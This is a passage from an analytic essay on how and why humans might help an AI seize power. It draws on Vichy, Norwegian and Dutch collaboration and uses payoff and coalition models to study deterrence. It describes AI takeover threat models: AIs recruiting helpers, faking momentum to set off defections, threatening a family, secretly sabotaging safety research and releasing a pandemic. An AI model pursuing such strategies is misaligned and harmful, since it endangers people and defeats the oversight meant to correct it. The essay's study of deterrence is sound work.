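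Even if the result is right, an association with Pétain would raise the number of collaborators in a town from, say, 100 to 107. His endorsement may have mattered much more across France, but a comparison between towns cannot measure that because people in every town heard it.

### Nationalism, railways and control of territory

*Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) argues from a case study of France that a strong sense of nationality doesn't reliably protect a country from collaboration, because leaders connect love of country to their other political aims. Vichy chose to collaborate although it could have gone on fighting in 1940. Many on the French right blamed the left for the country's decline, and before the war some had repeated the slogan "rather Hitler than Blum", referring to Léon Blum, the socialist prime minister. They could see defeat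 as a chance to save the country from the left.

Pétain told the French that collaboration was patriotic, and a president could similarly say that working with an AI was the best way to protect humanity. This weakens the hope that loyalty to humanity would keep people from siding with an AI. A case study of one country can show that leaders make such appeals, but not how often.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, asked whether an occupier meets less resistance when it lets local people govern. They compared French communes just on either side of the demarcation line between the German-run and Vichy-run zones. If the line's exact position was arbitrary, these communes should have been alike except for who governed them. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side, and argued that groups with a share in government had less reason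 to fight.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, reply that the line was not arbitrary in the way that mattered. In several places it ran close to important double-track railways, which ended up mostly on the German side, and railways were what saboteurs attacked. Within 20 kilometres of the line, communes in the German zone had nearly three times as much double track as those in the Vichy zone. The French government's history site Chemins de mémoire, in *La ligne de démarcation*, adds that the Germans kept altering the line locally. Kocher and Monteiro used Ferwerda and Miller's own counts of sabotage but separated the communes with a double-track railway from the rest:

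| Average acts of sabotage per commune, within 20 km of the line | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Without one | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Once the railways are taken into account, the German zone no longer has more sabotage. Self-government may still have made a difference, because only 139 of these communes had such a railway, and their totals varied so much that the data can't rule out a difference of one or two acts per commune in either direction. *Lines of Demarcation* concludes more broadly that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research behind it.

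In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that collaboration tends to follow territorial control. When one side firmly controls an area, more people give it food, labour and information, because it can protect those who help and punish those who don't. Their private sympathies may hardly change. Kalyvas drew on many civil wars and studied in detail the conflict in the Greek region of Argolis during the German occupation.

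Suppose a village has 200 adults, of whom ten support the occupier, ten hate him, and 180 want to be left alone. The occupier might get useful information from 60 people if his soldiers sleep in the village, but from only five if the partisans sleep there. The villagers' opinions would be the same in both cases, but an outsider who compared the totals would think they had changed.

Cagé and colleagues found about 7% fewer listed collaborators per head in the Vichy zone than in the German zone. This fits this account, since people in the German zone had more opportunity to work for the Germans, but the comparison relies on the same doubtful list. Kalyvas also uses "collaboration" broadly, for any help to either side. That includes acts that do little to put anyone in power, such as a woman giving soldiers bread because they are standing in her kitchen.

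### When Germany began to lose

Support for Vichy declined from 1941 as food grew scarce, well before Germany's defeat was certain. In November 1942 German troops moved into the southern zone, which weakened the case for collaborating for reasons of state, since much of that case had rested on keeping part of France unoccupied. In February 1943 Vichy introduced compulsory labour service in Germany. About 600,000 French workers went there under this and other schemes, while many young men hid in the countryside and some joined armed bands. Labour service probably turned more people against the regime than any argument had, because a family with a son of twenty could no longer avoid being involved.

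Resistance grew fastest at the end of the occupation. Kocher and Monteiro counted acts of sabotage in four French departments before the Allied landings of June 1944. Comparing their count with Ferwerda and Miller's totals suggests that about two-thirds of the sabotage came after the landings, when Allied armies were in France and resisters had orders to cut the railways. The two teams counted slightly differently, so the proportion is approximate.

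Some collaborators changed sides too. The Paris police, who had carried out the arrests of July 1942, went on strike in August 1944 and took part in the uprising that helped free the city. In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of NSB members and their families fled eastward on 5 September 1944 because of a rumour that the Allies were about to arrive.

Others became more committed as their side weakened. Nasjonal Samling reached its highest membership in late 1943, months after the German defeat at Stalingrad. Joseph Darnand, a decorated soldier of both wars, escaped from a German prison camp in 1940 and swore revenge on the Nazis. As late as 1943 he approached the Resistance, but he also led the Milice, and he ended the war in the uniform of the Waffen-SS. Cagé and colleagues think that men like him had tied their reputation as heroes to Pétain's and could not abandon Pétain without losing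 it.

Darnand also had a simpler reason to stay. Pierre Pucheu, Vichy's former interior minister, travelled to French North Africa in 1943 to join the other side. The Free French authorities arrested and tried him, then shot him in March 1944. After that, a collaborator responsible for deaths could reasonably conclude that changing sides would not save him.

### Trials and amnesties

Resisters and crowds killed about 9,000 suspected collaborators in France without a proper trial, most of them around the time of the liberation. The courts then took over, and all three countries tried people on a large scale:

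| | People punished by the courts | Share of population | Executed after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 95,000 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Netherlands | about 65,000 | 0.7% | about 40 |
| Norway | about 46,000 | 1.5% | 25 Norwegians |

These numbers do not rank the countries by guilt, because countries punished different things. Norway made membership of Nasjonal Samling an offence, so its courts punished thousands of people who had done little except join, mostly with fines. More than half of the French sentences were only for "national degradation", which took away civil rights such as the vote. Norway shot Quisling in October 1945, and France shot Brasillach, Darnand and Pétain's deputy, Pierre Laval. General de Gaulle commuted Pétain's death sentence to life imprisonment.

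Most of the others did not stay in prison for long. France passed broad amnesties in 1951 and 1953, and by 1964 nobody convicted of wartime collaboration was still in prison. Carré received a death sentence in 1949 but went free in 1954. Bousquet received five years of national degradation, but the court lifted the sentence at once because he had also helped the Resistance. He became a successful banker. Prosecutors did not charge him with crimes against humanity until 1991, and a gunman killed him in 1993 before the trial.

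The amnesties helped people live together again, but they showed that a well-connected official could help deport thousands of people and keep his career. The men who wrote the orders often fared better after the war than the men who carried guns. Anyone who wants to deter collaboration with an AI would want officials to fare worse than gunmen, since an official can give an AI far more help.

### From German occupation to AI takeover

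The party figures of five to fourteen members per thousand count people already living under German rule, when refusing could be dangerous and joining brought benefits, so they are not a forecast of how many people would help an AI. An AI that had not yet taken over would be recruiting in countries with working police and courts. Its position would be closer to Hitler's in December 1939, when Quisling came to Berlin and urged him to occupy Norway. Quisling had almost no following at home, and Germany conquered the country with its own forces. His party's membership grew after the conquest.

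So the occupation is better evidence about what people would do once an AI visibly controlled a place than about whether they would help it take control. Kalyvas's pattern would probably hold under an AI, because it depends on ordinary people wanting safety, not on anything special about the ruler. It might even be stronger, since German soldiers could not be in every village, whereas Shulman's AI could watch people through their phones. An AI would probably also rely on existing institutions, at least at first, since using a police force would be easier than building one. Carré's choice and the Henneicke Column's did not depend on the buyer being German either.

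Other findings depend on Germany's need for people, which an AI with good enough robots would not have. The Norwegian teachers won because Quisling could not run the schools without them. Vichy could bargain only because Germany wanted its police, factories and food, and even then Vichy got little in return. Most French people neither collaborated nor resisted, but they could still hurt Germany by working slowly, because it depended on them to harvest crops and drive trains.

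It also mattered that the occupiers were human. Dutch and Norwegian volunteers could imagine themselves as partners in a German-led Europe because Nazi racial theory ranked them highly. The Nazis meant to destroy Poland as a nation and did not try to set up a government like Vichy there, so Poles had little chance of collaborating as a state even if they wanted to. An AI has no race or nation to favour and would lack that kind of appeal, though it could tell each group separately that it was the favoured one.

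Above all, people knew that Germany could lose. Resisters could wait for the Allied armies, and collaborators had reason to hedge because they might be put on trial. The threat of punishment could still deter people while an AI's success was in doubt, and Pucheu's fate suggests that it should come with a credible promise of leniency for those who change their minds early. But no court would try the helpers of an AI that had taken lasting control, so the threat would not deter anyone who was certain the AI would win.

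## When would siding with an AI pay, and would it keep its promises?

Someone deciding selfishly whether to help an AI would consider how likely it is to win and whether it would reward her afterwards. A simple model shows how these two judgements combine.

### One person's choice

Suppose that she is one of many possible helpers, and that nothing she does will affect who wins. The AI wins with probability *p*. If it wins, it keeps its promise to her with probability *q*, and she then ends up better off than the bystanders by an amount *G*. If it breaks the promise, she ends up like everybody else. If humans win, she pays a penalty *L* in prison, money or disgrace. Compared with standing aside, helping brings an expected gain of *pqG* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so it pays when

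*p* > *L* / (*L* + *qG*)

Suppose *G* is 100 and the penalty *L* is 50. If the AI has a 50% chance of keeping its promise, she gains by helping when she thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. If it has only a 10% chance of keeping its promise, that threshold rises to 83%. If the chance of keeping its promise is 50% but *L* is only 10, the threshold falls to 17%. These numbers only illustrate the model, since nobody can measure any of the four quantities.

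The formula leaves out how bad the AI's victory would be for everyone, because if one person can't affect whether the AI wins, its victory will be equally bad whether she helps or not. A thousand people who all want humans to win could therefore each conclude that they should help the AI.

By the same reasoning, the most dangerous AIs can be the most tempting to help, because *G* measures how much better off she would be than the bystanders. If the AI would let bystanders die, a place among the survivors might be worth 10,000 instead of 100. Then even a 1% chance that the AI keeps its promise lowers the threshold to 33%.

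People whose help would change the AI's chance of winning also have to count how much worse off they would be under AI rule. Suppose an engineer could raise that chance by two percentage points, and AI rule would leave her 1,000 points worse off than human rule. Helping then loses her 20 points on average. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of keeping its promise, the basic model, which leaves out this loss, gives her a gain of 10 points for helping. Including the loss leaves her 10 points worse off. So the people who could help an AI most also have the strongest selfish reason to refuse, provided they realise how much their help matters.

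### Expectations that feed on themselves

People's guesses about who will win can affect the outcome. Imagine that an AI has a 20% chance of victory without help, and that each of 100 officials who helped it would add half a percentage point. Ten of them would help if they thought its chance was at least 15%, twenty if at least 24%, thirty if at least 34% and forty if at least 48%. The first ten join at once, which raises the AI's chance to 25% and brings in the next twenty. That raises it to 35%, so another thirty join. Its chance is now 50%, so the remaining forty join too and raise it to 70%.

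If the first ten had wanted a 21% chance before helping, nobody would have done so. The officials' attitudes would be almost the same in both cases, so an opinion poll would be a poor way to predict which would happen.

An AI would therefore gain from looking like the likely winner, so it might spread rumours or stage defections. The lakeside towns that deserted the Aztecs could see how the siege was going, but people deciding whether to help an AI might not be able to tell who was winning. Governments could stop a cascade of defections by catching the first few helpers. They could also start one by accident if they exaggerated an AI's strength to frighten the public into taking it seriously.

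### Threats, loyalty, belief and family

In the model, only the human side punishes people. If the AI would also harm people who refused it, by an amount *T*, then *T* is added to *qG* in the denominator. With a penalty of 50 and a 10% chance of payment, a guaranteed harm of 90 would lower the threshold from 83% to 33%. But threats to harm people after a victory have the same weakness as promises, since an AI that had won would have little reason to hunt down everyone who once refused it. By contrast, the engineer whose daughter the AI has photographed is in danger now, whoever ends up winning.

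Loyalty to other people raises the threshold. If she would feel guilty about betraying them whoever won, and *C* is how bad that guilt would be for her, the threshold becomes (*L* + *C*) / (*L* + *qG*). With the first set of numbers, a *C* of 25 raises it from 50% to 75%. A *C* of 50 raises it to 100%, so helping wouldn't be worthwhile even if the AI were certain to win. Many people probably have a *C* at least that large and would never make the calculation.

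A successionist may feel pride where others feel guilt, which makes *C* negative. She might help an AI that will probably lose, and she might not ask for anything in return. Having a family can make someone more or less willing to help. A father might help the AI for a tiny chance of saving his children, or refuse because his arrest would ruin them.

### Why the AI might not pay

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the fullest argument for a low *q*. It discusses a bargain in which humanity lets a young AI become superintelligent in return for a share of the universe, but the argument applies equally to Marta and the AI that rents her machines.

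People often keep promises even when they could get away with breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to evolution. A good reputation helped our ancestors, and it was easier for natural selection to produce a general dislike of cheating than an accurate sense of when cheating was safe. They doubt that training would give an AI the same instinct. Without it, an AI that had taken over would need a practical reason to reward its helpers, and nobody could punish it if it didn't.

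An AI's promise to its human allies poses a commitment problem, which arises when someone will later gain by breaking a promise that nobody can enforce. Players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, but cheating in the last round can't be punished. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the European powers that drove Native Americans off land guaranteed by treaty believed they were playing the last round.

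Courts normally solve this problem for small bargains. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) call contracts the law's basic tool for making cooperation credible, but they note that contracts between people and AIs are at best unenforceable today. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides profit from many small exchanges. Even then, they say, a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be too large for courts to enforce, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Marta's bargain has the same weakness, since the AI's victory would remove the court that could enforce it.

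The AI might make a promise sincerely and still break it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a young AI that becomes superintelligent to an adult who does not feel bound by what he promised at age four. The AI that wins may also be a successor to the one that made the promise. If three successors took over in turn, and each had an 80% chance of keeping the previous AI's promises, the helper would have only a 51% chance of being rewarded. Ongoing rewards are riskier than one-time rewards. If an AI had a 99% chance each year of keeping a village safe, the village would have about a 60% chance of staying safe for fifty years.

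Helpers would have more reason to trust an AI's promise if they could check it, but they can't yet read an AI's future decisions in its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working, and the salesman's assurances barely help if every salesman gives them. Their *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?* adds that humans reward honest and dishonest AIs equally because they can't tell them apart, so an AI gains nothing by being honest.

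An AI could also keep a promise in a way that made it worthless. In 1757 Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's army, betrayed his ruler in return for the East India Company's help in becoming nawab. He got the title, but the Company soon held the real power, and in 1760 it replaced him with his son-in-law. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this case but acknowledge that many other rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had helped them.

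### Why it might pay after all

A victorious AI would need only a tiny share of its resources to reward a few helpers. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare humanity just because doing so would take similarly few resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would not send it.

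Collaborators would be asking for far less. If 10,000 of them each wanted the sunlight that falls on one hectare, the equivalent request to Arnault would be for less than a hundredth of a cent. He might also treat someone who had once done him a great service differently from a stranger. But the small size of the request helps only if the AI has at least a slight wish to grant it, and a slight wish to be rid of its helpers would count just as much against them.

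Concern for its reputation could give an AI a stronger motive to keep its promises while it still needs others to trust it. If several AIs shared power after the takeover, the others might be reluctant to deal with one that had cheated its human allies. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, summarises Assadi's argument that property rights have been a useful way to coordinate throughout history, so very capable AIs would want some version of them too. But they might want a version that covered only AIs, and they would lose little by breaking a promise to Marta if nobody heard about it.

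An AI may also have learned a habit of honesty. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* suggests that AIs trained on human writing will tend to avoid actions that few people would take, and that norms such as promise-keeping may make them reluctant to break a credible deal. This is plausible for AIs in general, but an AI that attempts a takeover has already overcome some strong inhibitions. Suppose half of all AIs have a firm habit of keeping promises, and that 10% of these and 40% of the others would attempt a takeover if they could. Then only one in five of the AIs that attempted a takeover would be promise-keepers. AIs that attempt a takeover could still treat their allies honourably, as some criminals do.

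Better technology might make promises checkable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their institute's work on programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only when it can prove the other will cooperate with it, and two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AIs could check one another in a similar way, but that people can't analyse an AI's mind well enough to do so. An AI might offer its human helpers tools for this, but they would have to trust the tools. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that credible commitment makes threats more effective as well as agreements.

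Collaborators can rely less on trust by asking for payment in advance, as a spy might. If Marta receives 20 points now and can keep them whoever wins, the threshold at a 10% chance of later payment falls from 83% to 50%. She could also help in stages and stop if a payment didn't arrive. Neither method guarantees rewards that the AI can give only after it wins, such as a safe place to live under its rule.

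If an AI has no rivals left, its promises of ongoing benefits deserve very little trust, and its promises of small, one-time rewards perhaps a little more. An AI that still has rivals is more likely to keep its promises. A helper who wants the AI to win completely is therefore hoping for the situation in which it would have the least reason to reward her.

### Barnett and his critics

Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the Spanish conquests, thinks that people and unaligned AIs could live together by trading. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), he imagines AIs that sell their labour and buy what they want, so they don't need to seize it. They would respect human property partly because stealing it would weaken the rule of law, which they also rely on. They might not want a norm that lets the strong rob the weak, because newer models will eventually make them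 obsolete too.

A commenter, Marcel D, replied that each AI would know that its own theft made little difference to the norm, and might as well steal before the others did. Barnett answered that ordinary laws would deal with individual theft, but robbing all humans would require a collective decision, which AIs would have reason to oppose. This reply seems fair as long as AIs expect to become obsolete. But once an AI could build successors that reliably shared its goals, it would no longer have to fear them.

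In December 2024 he went further in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, arguing that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to deceive people. If such an AI wanted only to make paperclips, it could buy or make them openly, whereas theft or violence would risk people switching it off. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents fight when bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things.

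The AI researcher Steven Byrnes compared this to giving burglars our money so that they needn't break in. He wrote that wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for ways to get it. He imagined an AI that expected to double its wealth if certain people fell ill and died, and so secretly released a pandemic despite a 40% chance of being discovered. Fearon's bargain would not help, because an AI that offered not to do this in return for money would be committing extortion and could come back for more. As humans grew weaker, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered only a painless death to those who did not resist.

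Barnett conceded that extortion could happen but thought people would still end up richer than if AI had never existed. He argued that once humans had little influence, AIs would have little reason to attack them. Byrnes replied that human norms last because most people care about them for their own sake. He argued that if nearly every citizen, judge and soldier were a sociopath, a society could rely only on rules that somebody had the power to enforce, including against the enforcers.

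Their disagreement depends partly on whether any AI could win outright. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett wrote that he thought it unlikely any single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. If he is right, an AI must keep dealing with others, and honesty may benefit it. But helping an AI take over moves it towards a position where Barnett's reasons for trusting it no longer apply, so his argument supports legal trade with AIs much better than it supports collaborating in a takeover.

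### Punishment, rewards and amnesty

Governments can change the collaborator's calculation by changing *L*, *p* and *G*. The penalty needed to deter her rises steeply with the AI's chances. With *G* at 100, it has to be at least:

| Chance that the AI wins | If it has a 50% chance of paying | If it has a 10% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 |
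| 95% | 950 | 190 |

These penalties are averages across collaborators who are caught and those who are not. If the authorities catch only one in five, they have to punish that one five times as severely as the average, so better detection can replace longer sentences. When the AI is almost certain to win, no believable punishment is enough to deter people. The table also shows that convincing people that an AI has a 10% rather than a 50% chance of keeping its word deters them as much as making the penalty five times larger. Explaining the commitment problem to people who work in data centres and ministries would be a cheap deterrent, but it would not work on anyone who had already received a large advance.

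Paying people to report an AI's offer has the same effect in the formula as loyalty, because a collaborator who accepts the offer gives up the reward. In the first example, a reward of 25 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. In most successful cases, American law already gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. A reward for reporting AIs would attract false reports, so the authorities would have to pay only for evidence they could confirm.

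Harsh punishment can trap people who have already helped an AI. Suppose a collaborator thinks the AI has a 40% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10% chance of paying her. If she stays with it, her expected reward is 4 points and her expected punishment is 30, for a net of −26. She would do better to give herself up if the penalty for confessing were below 26 points, but to keep quiet if it were the full 50. Pucheu's execution trapped men like Darnand in this way.

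But a general amnesty that everybody expects makes it safer to help the AI in the first place, as when *L* falls to 10 and the threshold to 17%. Leniency would do less harm if it went only to people who came forward with useful information before the authorities identified them. Competition authorities do something similar when they spare the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess, which makes every member afraid that another will confess first.

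A fair share in the gains from AI would make bribes less attractive. An extra £100,000 a year multiplies an income of £10,000 by eleven but only doubles an income of £100,000. People with good prospects would also lose more if convicted, so their *L* is higher, as it was for the Bengal Army's officers nearing a pension. A fair share would not deter someone who wanted high office or revenge, and a share that people expected to lose at the next election would have much less effect than a pension they trusted.

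Humans can also offer the AI something in return for its cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that bargains with misaligned AIs could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones built later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of promising resources to an AI that discloses how its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. It adds that such a deal needs gains for both sides and credible promises. These factors roughly multiply, so one weak factor is enough to prevent a deal. Here the AI has to worry about *q*. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting an AI's right not to be shut down as AI systems grew more capable. If AIs learned that people broke such promises, they would have more reason to look for human collaborators.

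### Would the law reach a collaborator?

Treason is the obvious charge against someone who sides with an AI, but its legal definition fits badly. In the United States, treason means levying war against the country or adhering to its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. Courts have usually taken an enemy to be a foreign power in open conflict with the country, and an AI is legally somebody's property. The Supreme Court said in 1807 that levying war requires "a body of men" assembled for the purpose, which would cover a human militia fighting for an AI but perhaps not a group of programs. Before AI made the question pressing, Pacific Standard's *A Guide to Treason 2.0* discussed whether a foreign cyberattack could count as levying war.

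Treason is also difficult to prove. *AI Labs Wouldn't be Convicted of Treason or Sedition* notes that the United States has convicted fewer than twelve people of it, and that the Constitution requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act. If someone dealt with an AI only through a keyboard, there might be no human witnesses.

Seditious conspiracy, which covers plans to overthrow the government by force, requires an agreement between two or more persons. Two human helpers could commit it together, but it is doubtful whether one human and an AI could. Espionage laws may not apply either if no foreign government is involved.

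A general rule against helping others commit crimes raises a similar difficulty, because it applies only if somebody committed the crime. Schnader (2019) warned in *Mal-Who?* of autonomous programs whose acts the law could not attribute to anyone. American law does treat a person who deliberately causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself, and prosecutors could use that rule against someone who directed an AI at a target. The rule would fit a helper who merely followed the AI's instructions less well. Just Security, a website on national-security law, explains that helping a crime normally requires a deliberate act and often a specific intention, but that a defendant can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The machinist would therefore go free, but an accountant who deliberately avoided looking at certain invoices might be held liable.

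Much of what collaborators do would be an ordinary crime. The researcher who copies the weights abroad is stealing trade secrets, which is punishable by up to ten years in prison in the United States. Marta has probably defrauded her employer. The politician who lets an AI run his campaign and agrees to govern for it may have broken no law until the AI uses force, though he could be the most useful of the three to the AI.

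Legislators could make it an offence to knowingly help an AI escape its operators' control or acquire weapons. The law would need to exempt people acting under threat, like the engineer, and people who only argue that AIs should have rights or even rule. American courts would protect most of that speech, because the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The law would not restrain a government that sided with an AI, because that government could repeal it or decline to prosecute.

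## Do defections turn the contest into one between mixed coalitions?

A government that sided with an AI would bring it an army, power stations and diplomats, and would presumably expect a say in what the alliance did. If several governments, companies or armed movements did the same, it might be misleading to describe the contest as humanity against the AIs.

Karnofsky would still describe the contest as AIs against humans if some humans defected, because he treats human helpers as instruments of the AIs. Hanson, Kulveit and Barnett doubt that AIs would ever form a single side. If they are right, coalitions would include both humans and AIs from the start. Kokotajlo expects that humans with AI advisers could defeat other humans and then find that the advisers were in charge.

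### Helpers as instruments

Many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems might check one another as rival armies do. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new weapons. But he thinks it fails if AIs as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because then only the owners would be rivals. Two enemy states might each rely on AI for air defence while both systems waited for the same opportunity to act against humans.

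He compares such AIs to people planning a revolution. They mostly avoid isolated attacks, which would fail, and then quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

Human allies don't change this picture much. They rent property for the AIs, and Karnofsky allows that some of the AIs' promises to them might be genuine, but the allies don't choose the AIs' goals.

Karnofsky's answer holds only if the AIs coordinate, as he assumes. Counting total resources can also hide how much a helper matters. In the imaginary contest between 100 points of human power and 70 points of AI power, the sides became equal when people with 15 points defected. If those 15 points belonged to one country and it changed its mind, the AIs would be 30 points behind again. A helper that can do that has bargaining power, and calling it an "instrument" is accurate only once the AIs can manage without it.

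### Alliances that are mixed from the start

Hanson finds it plausible that AIs will become powerful, but doubts that they will naturally unite against people. When Kokotajlo predicted that AIs would gang up on people much as people had on horses, Hanson answered that horses did not build humans, or bring them into a horse society with each human serving a particular horse. AIs, by contrast, will start out with owners, many of whom will compete with one another.

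Barnett makes a similar point about clever people. In principle they could unite to defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group and wouldn't gain much by acting as one. He expects future power struggles to divide the world along lines other than humans versus AIs.

Kulveit thinks a worldwide uprising of AI workers is unlikely because a company that runs thousands of AIs wants them to work for the company and will use other AIs to check that they do. He expects that AIs, companies, states and individual people will all have some power to act. He doesn't claim that this would be safe, since nobody knows how to make such a system serve humanity either.

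On this view, the sides are mixed before anybody defects. Two countries at war might each have their own AIs designing weapons, breaking codes and running the railways. Neither army would be fighting for AI rule, and an officer who took one country's plans to the other would be an ordinary traitor. He would become a collaborator in an AI takeover only if he knew that the AIs on his new side were using the war to gain power over people.

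Karnofsky replied to Kulveit that his argument assumes that companies will find effective ways to control their AIs, and that researchers don't agree on whether they will. Barnett's comparison also has a weakness, because AIs might share an interest that no human has, such as changing the rules about when people may switch them off. Clever people need the same things as everyone else and have less clever parents, neighbours and children. Workers in rival firms have often formed a union because they all wanted higher wages, but many workers never join one, and an AI that liked its job might not join the other AIs.

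### Advisers who become rulers

Kokotajlo imagines a war between a mixed coalition of people with AI advisers and people without them. By the end, the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down rebellions by the humans who don't. He thinks a takeover could happen even in a world full of AIs that people mostly control, if one AI was better than the rest but not much better.

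He doesn't explain the "somehow", but it could happen gradually. Suppose an army lets an AI plan its supplies. Units that follow the plans run out of fuel less often, so commanders who ignore them miss out on promotion. Three years later, hardly anyone in the army knows how to plan supplies. The AI then advises the government to postpone an election until the war is over. The ministers could refuse, but they can't fight the war without the AI, and they may think its advice is sensible. Nobody here is clearly a collaborator, except perhaps a minister who foresaw the takeover and stayed quiet to keep his job.

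Rival AIs might take over even while fighting each other. Quarrels among the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors did not stop them, and Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to exploit those quarrels and come out on top. He answers that the conquerors were presumably united "in the ways that mattered". That is difficult to test, because we can tell which ways mattered only after we know who won.

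### How to tell them apart

It helps to ask who sets a coalition's aims, who can leave it, and who holds power after it wins. The three views give different answers:

| | AIs against humans | Mixed from the start | Advisers become rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims? | The AIs | Human and AI blocs bargain over them | Humans at first, then the AIs |
| Who can leave? | Helpers can, but the AIs replace them | Any bloc, and its departure may change who wins | Humans at first, until they depend on the AIs |
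| Who holds power afterwards? | The AIs | The blocs that remain, which may include humans | The AIs |

The source of an aim is harder to trace than the source of an order. If a president accepts 98 of her AI adviser's 100 recommendations, the adviser may understand what she wants, or she may have come to want what it recommends. It would help if she wrote down her aims before consulting it. Suppose she writes in January that she will stop fighting once the border is safe. If her army is marching on the enemy's capital in June on the adviser's recommendation, her colleagues should ask what changed her mind.

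Being free to leave gives a helper little power over the AI if their departure makes no difference. Marta, the data-centre manager, can stop renting machines to the escaped AI, but the AI will find another supplier if it has enough money. A government that hosts the AI's only headquarters can do far more damage by withdrawing its support. The government might lose that power without noticing, for instance if the AI came to run its air defences and pay its soldiers.

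Who holds power after the victory ultimately matters most, and it also distinguishes an AI-enabled coup from a takeover. But by then it is usually too late to change the outcome, so people in a coalition would need earlier signs. They could ask who controls the weapons and the electricity, and whether the coalition's humans could shut down its AIs without losing the war.

The same distribution of power can fit all three views until the AIs act. Suppose three rival countries have 45, 30 and 25 points of power, and AIs supply 60% of the power in each. If the AIs obey their owners, this is an ordinary contest between countries, and the two weaker ones may ally against the strongest. If the AIs all unite, they have 60 points against the humans' 40, as Karnofsky would expect. If the two weaker countries win a war against the strongest and only then find that their AIs have stopped obeying, the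 AIs have 33 of the alliance's 55 points, and Kokotajlo is right.

### Which bloc tips the result?

A simple voting model can show how much human allies matter to an AI. Suppose an AI that acts as one bloc has 40% of the world's power, three human blocs have 25%, 20% and 15%, and any alliance with more than half the power wins. The AI needs only one human ally, since even the weakest bloc would bring its alliance to 55%. The humans can beat the AI only if all three blocs unite, because the two strongest have only 45% between them.

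The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, measures how often a bloc would decide the result if the blocs joined an alliance one at a time in random order. The deciding bloc is the one that takes the alliance past half, and a bloc's value is the proportion of all possible orders in which it does so.

Four blocs can arrive in 24 orders. The AI tips the result whenever it arrives second or third, because one or two human blocs lack a majority until the AI joins. That happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so the AI's value is 1/2. A human bloc tips the result if it arrives second, just after the AI, or third, after the other two human blocs. Each of these happens in two orders, so each human bloc's value is 4/24, or 1/6.

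So the AI has 40% of the power but half the influence, and the bloc with 25% has no more influence than the bloc with 15%. The AI can negotiate with each of the three blocs in turn and ally with whichever demands the least. Each bloc also has reason to worry that another will accept first and leave it on the losing side. The same kind of worry can set off a cascade of defections among individual officials.

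This account suggests that the AI could win easily, but it assumes that allies can agree how to divide the winnings and trust each other to keep the agreement. An AI's promises to its human allies are hard to rely on, and the allies' promises to one another may not be much more reliable.

### When promises don't bind

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) dropped that assumption in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, which studies how a ruling group forms when nobody can enforce political promises, as in a dictatorship. In their model, members of a winning coalition can turn on their allies after the victory. If decisions require only a majority weighted by power, any group with more than half of the coalition's power can throw out the rest, who then get nothing.

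A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it could throw out the rest and then hold together. Two blocs of unequal strength never form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger one would throw out the weaker. Three blocs do, as long as none outweighs the other two combined. Any two of them could throw out the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because the stronger would then throw it out.

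Often several self-enforcing coalitions are strong enough to win. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that a coalition's members split the winnings in proportion to their power, so each member prefers a winning coalition with as little total power as possible. The weakest self-enforcing coalition that can win therefore rules.

If the AI holds 40 points of power and three human blocs hold 25, 20 and 15, the AI can't rule with just one bloc, because it would be stronger than its ally and would throw that ally out. It can't rule with the 20- and 15-point blocs either, since it outweighs them 40 to 35. It could rule with the 25-point bloc and either of the others, in a coalition of 85 or 80 points.

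But the three human blocs have only 60 points in total, and none outweighs the other two combined. The bloc with 25 points gets 42% of the winnings in a coalition of all three and at most 31% in one with the AI. The other two also do better without the AI. So the three human blocs rule together, and the AI, which had half the influence by Shapley's measure, gets nothing.

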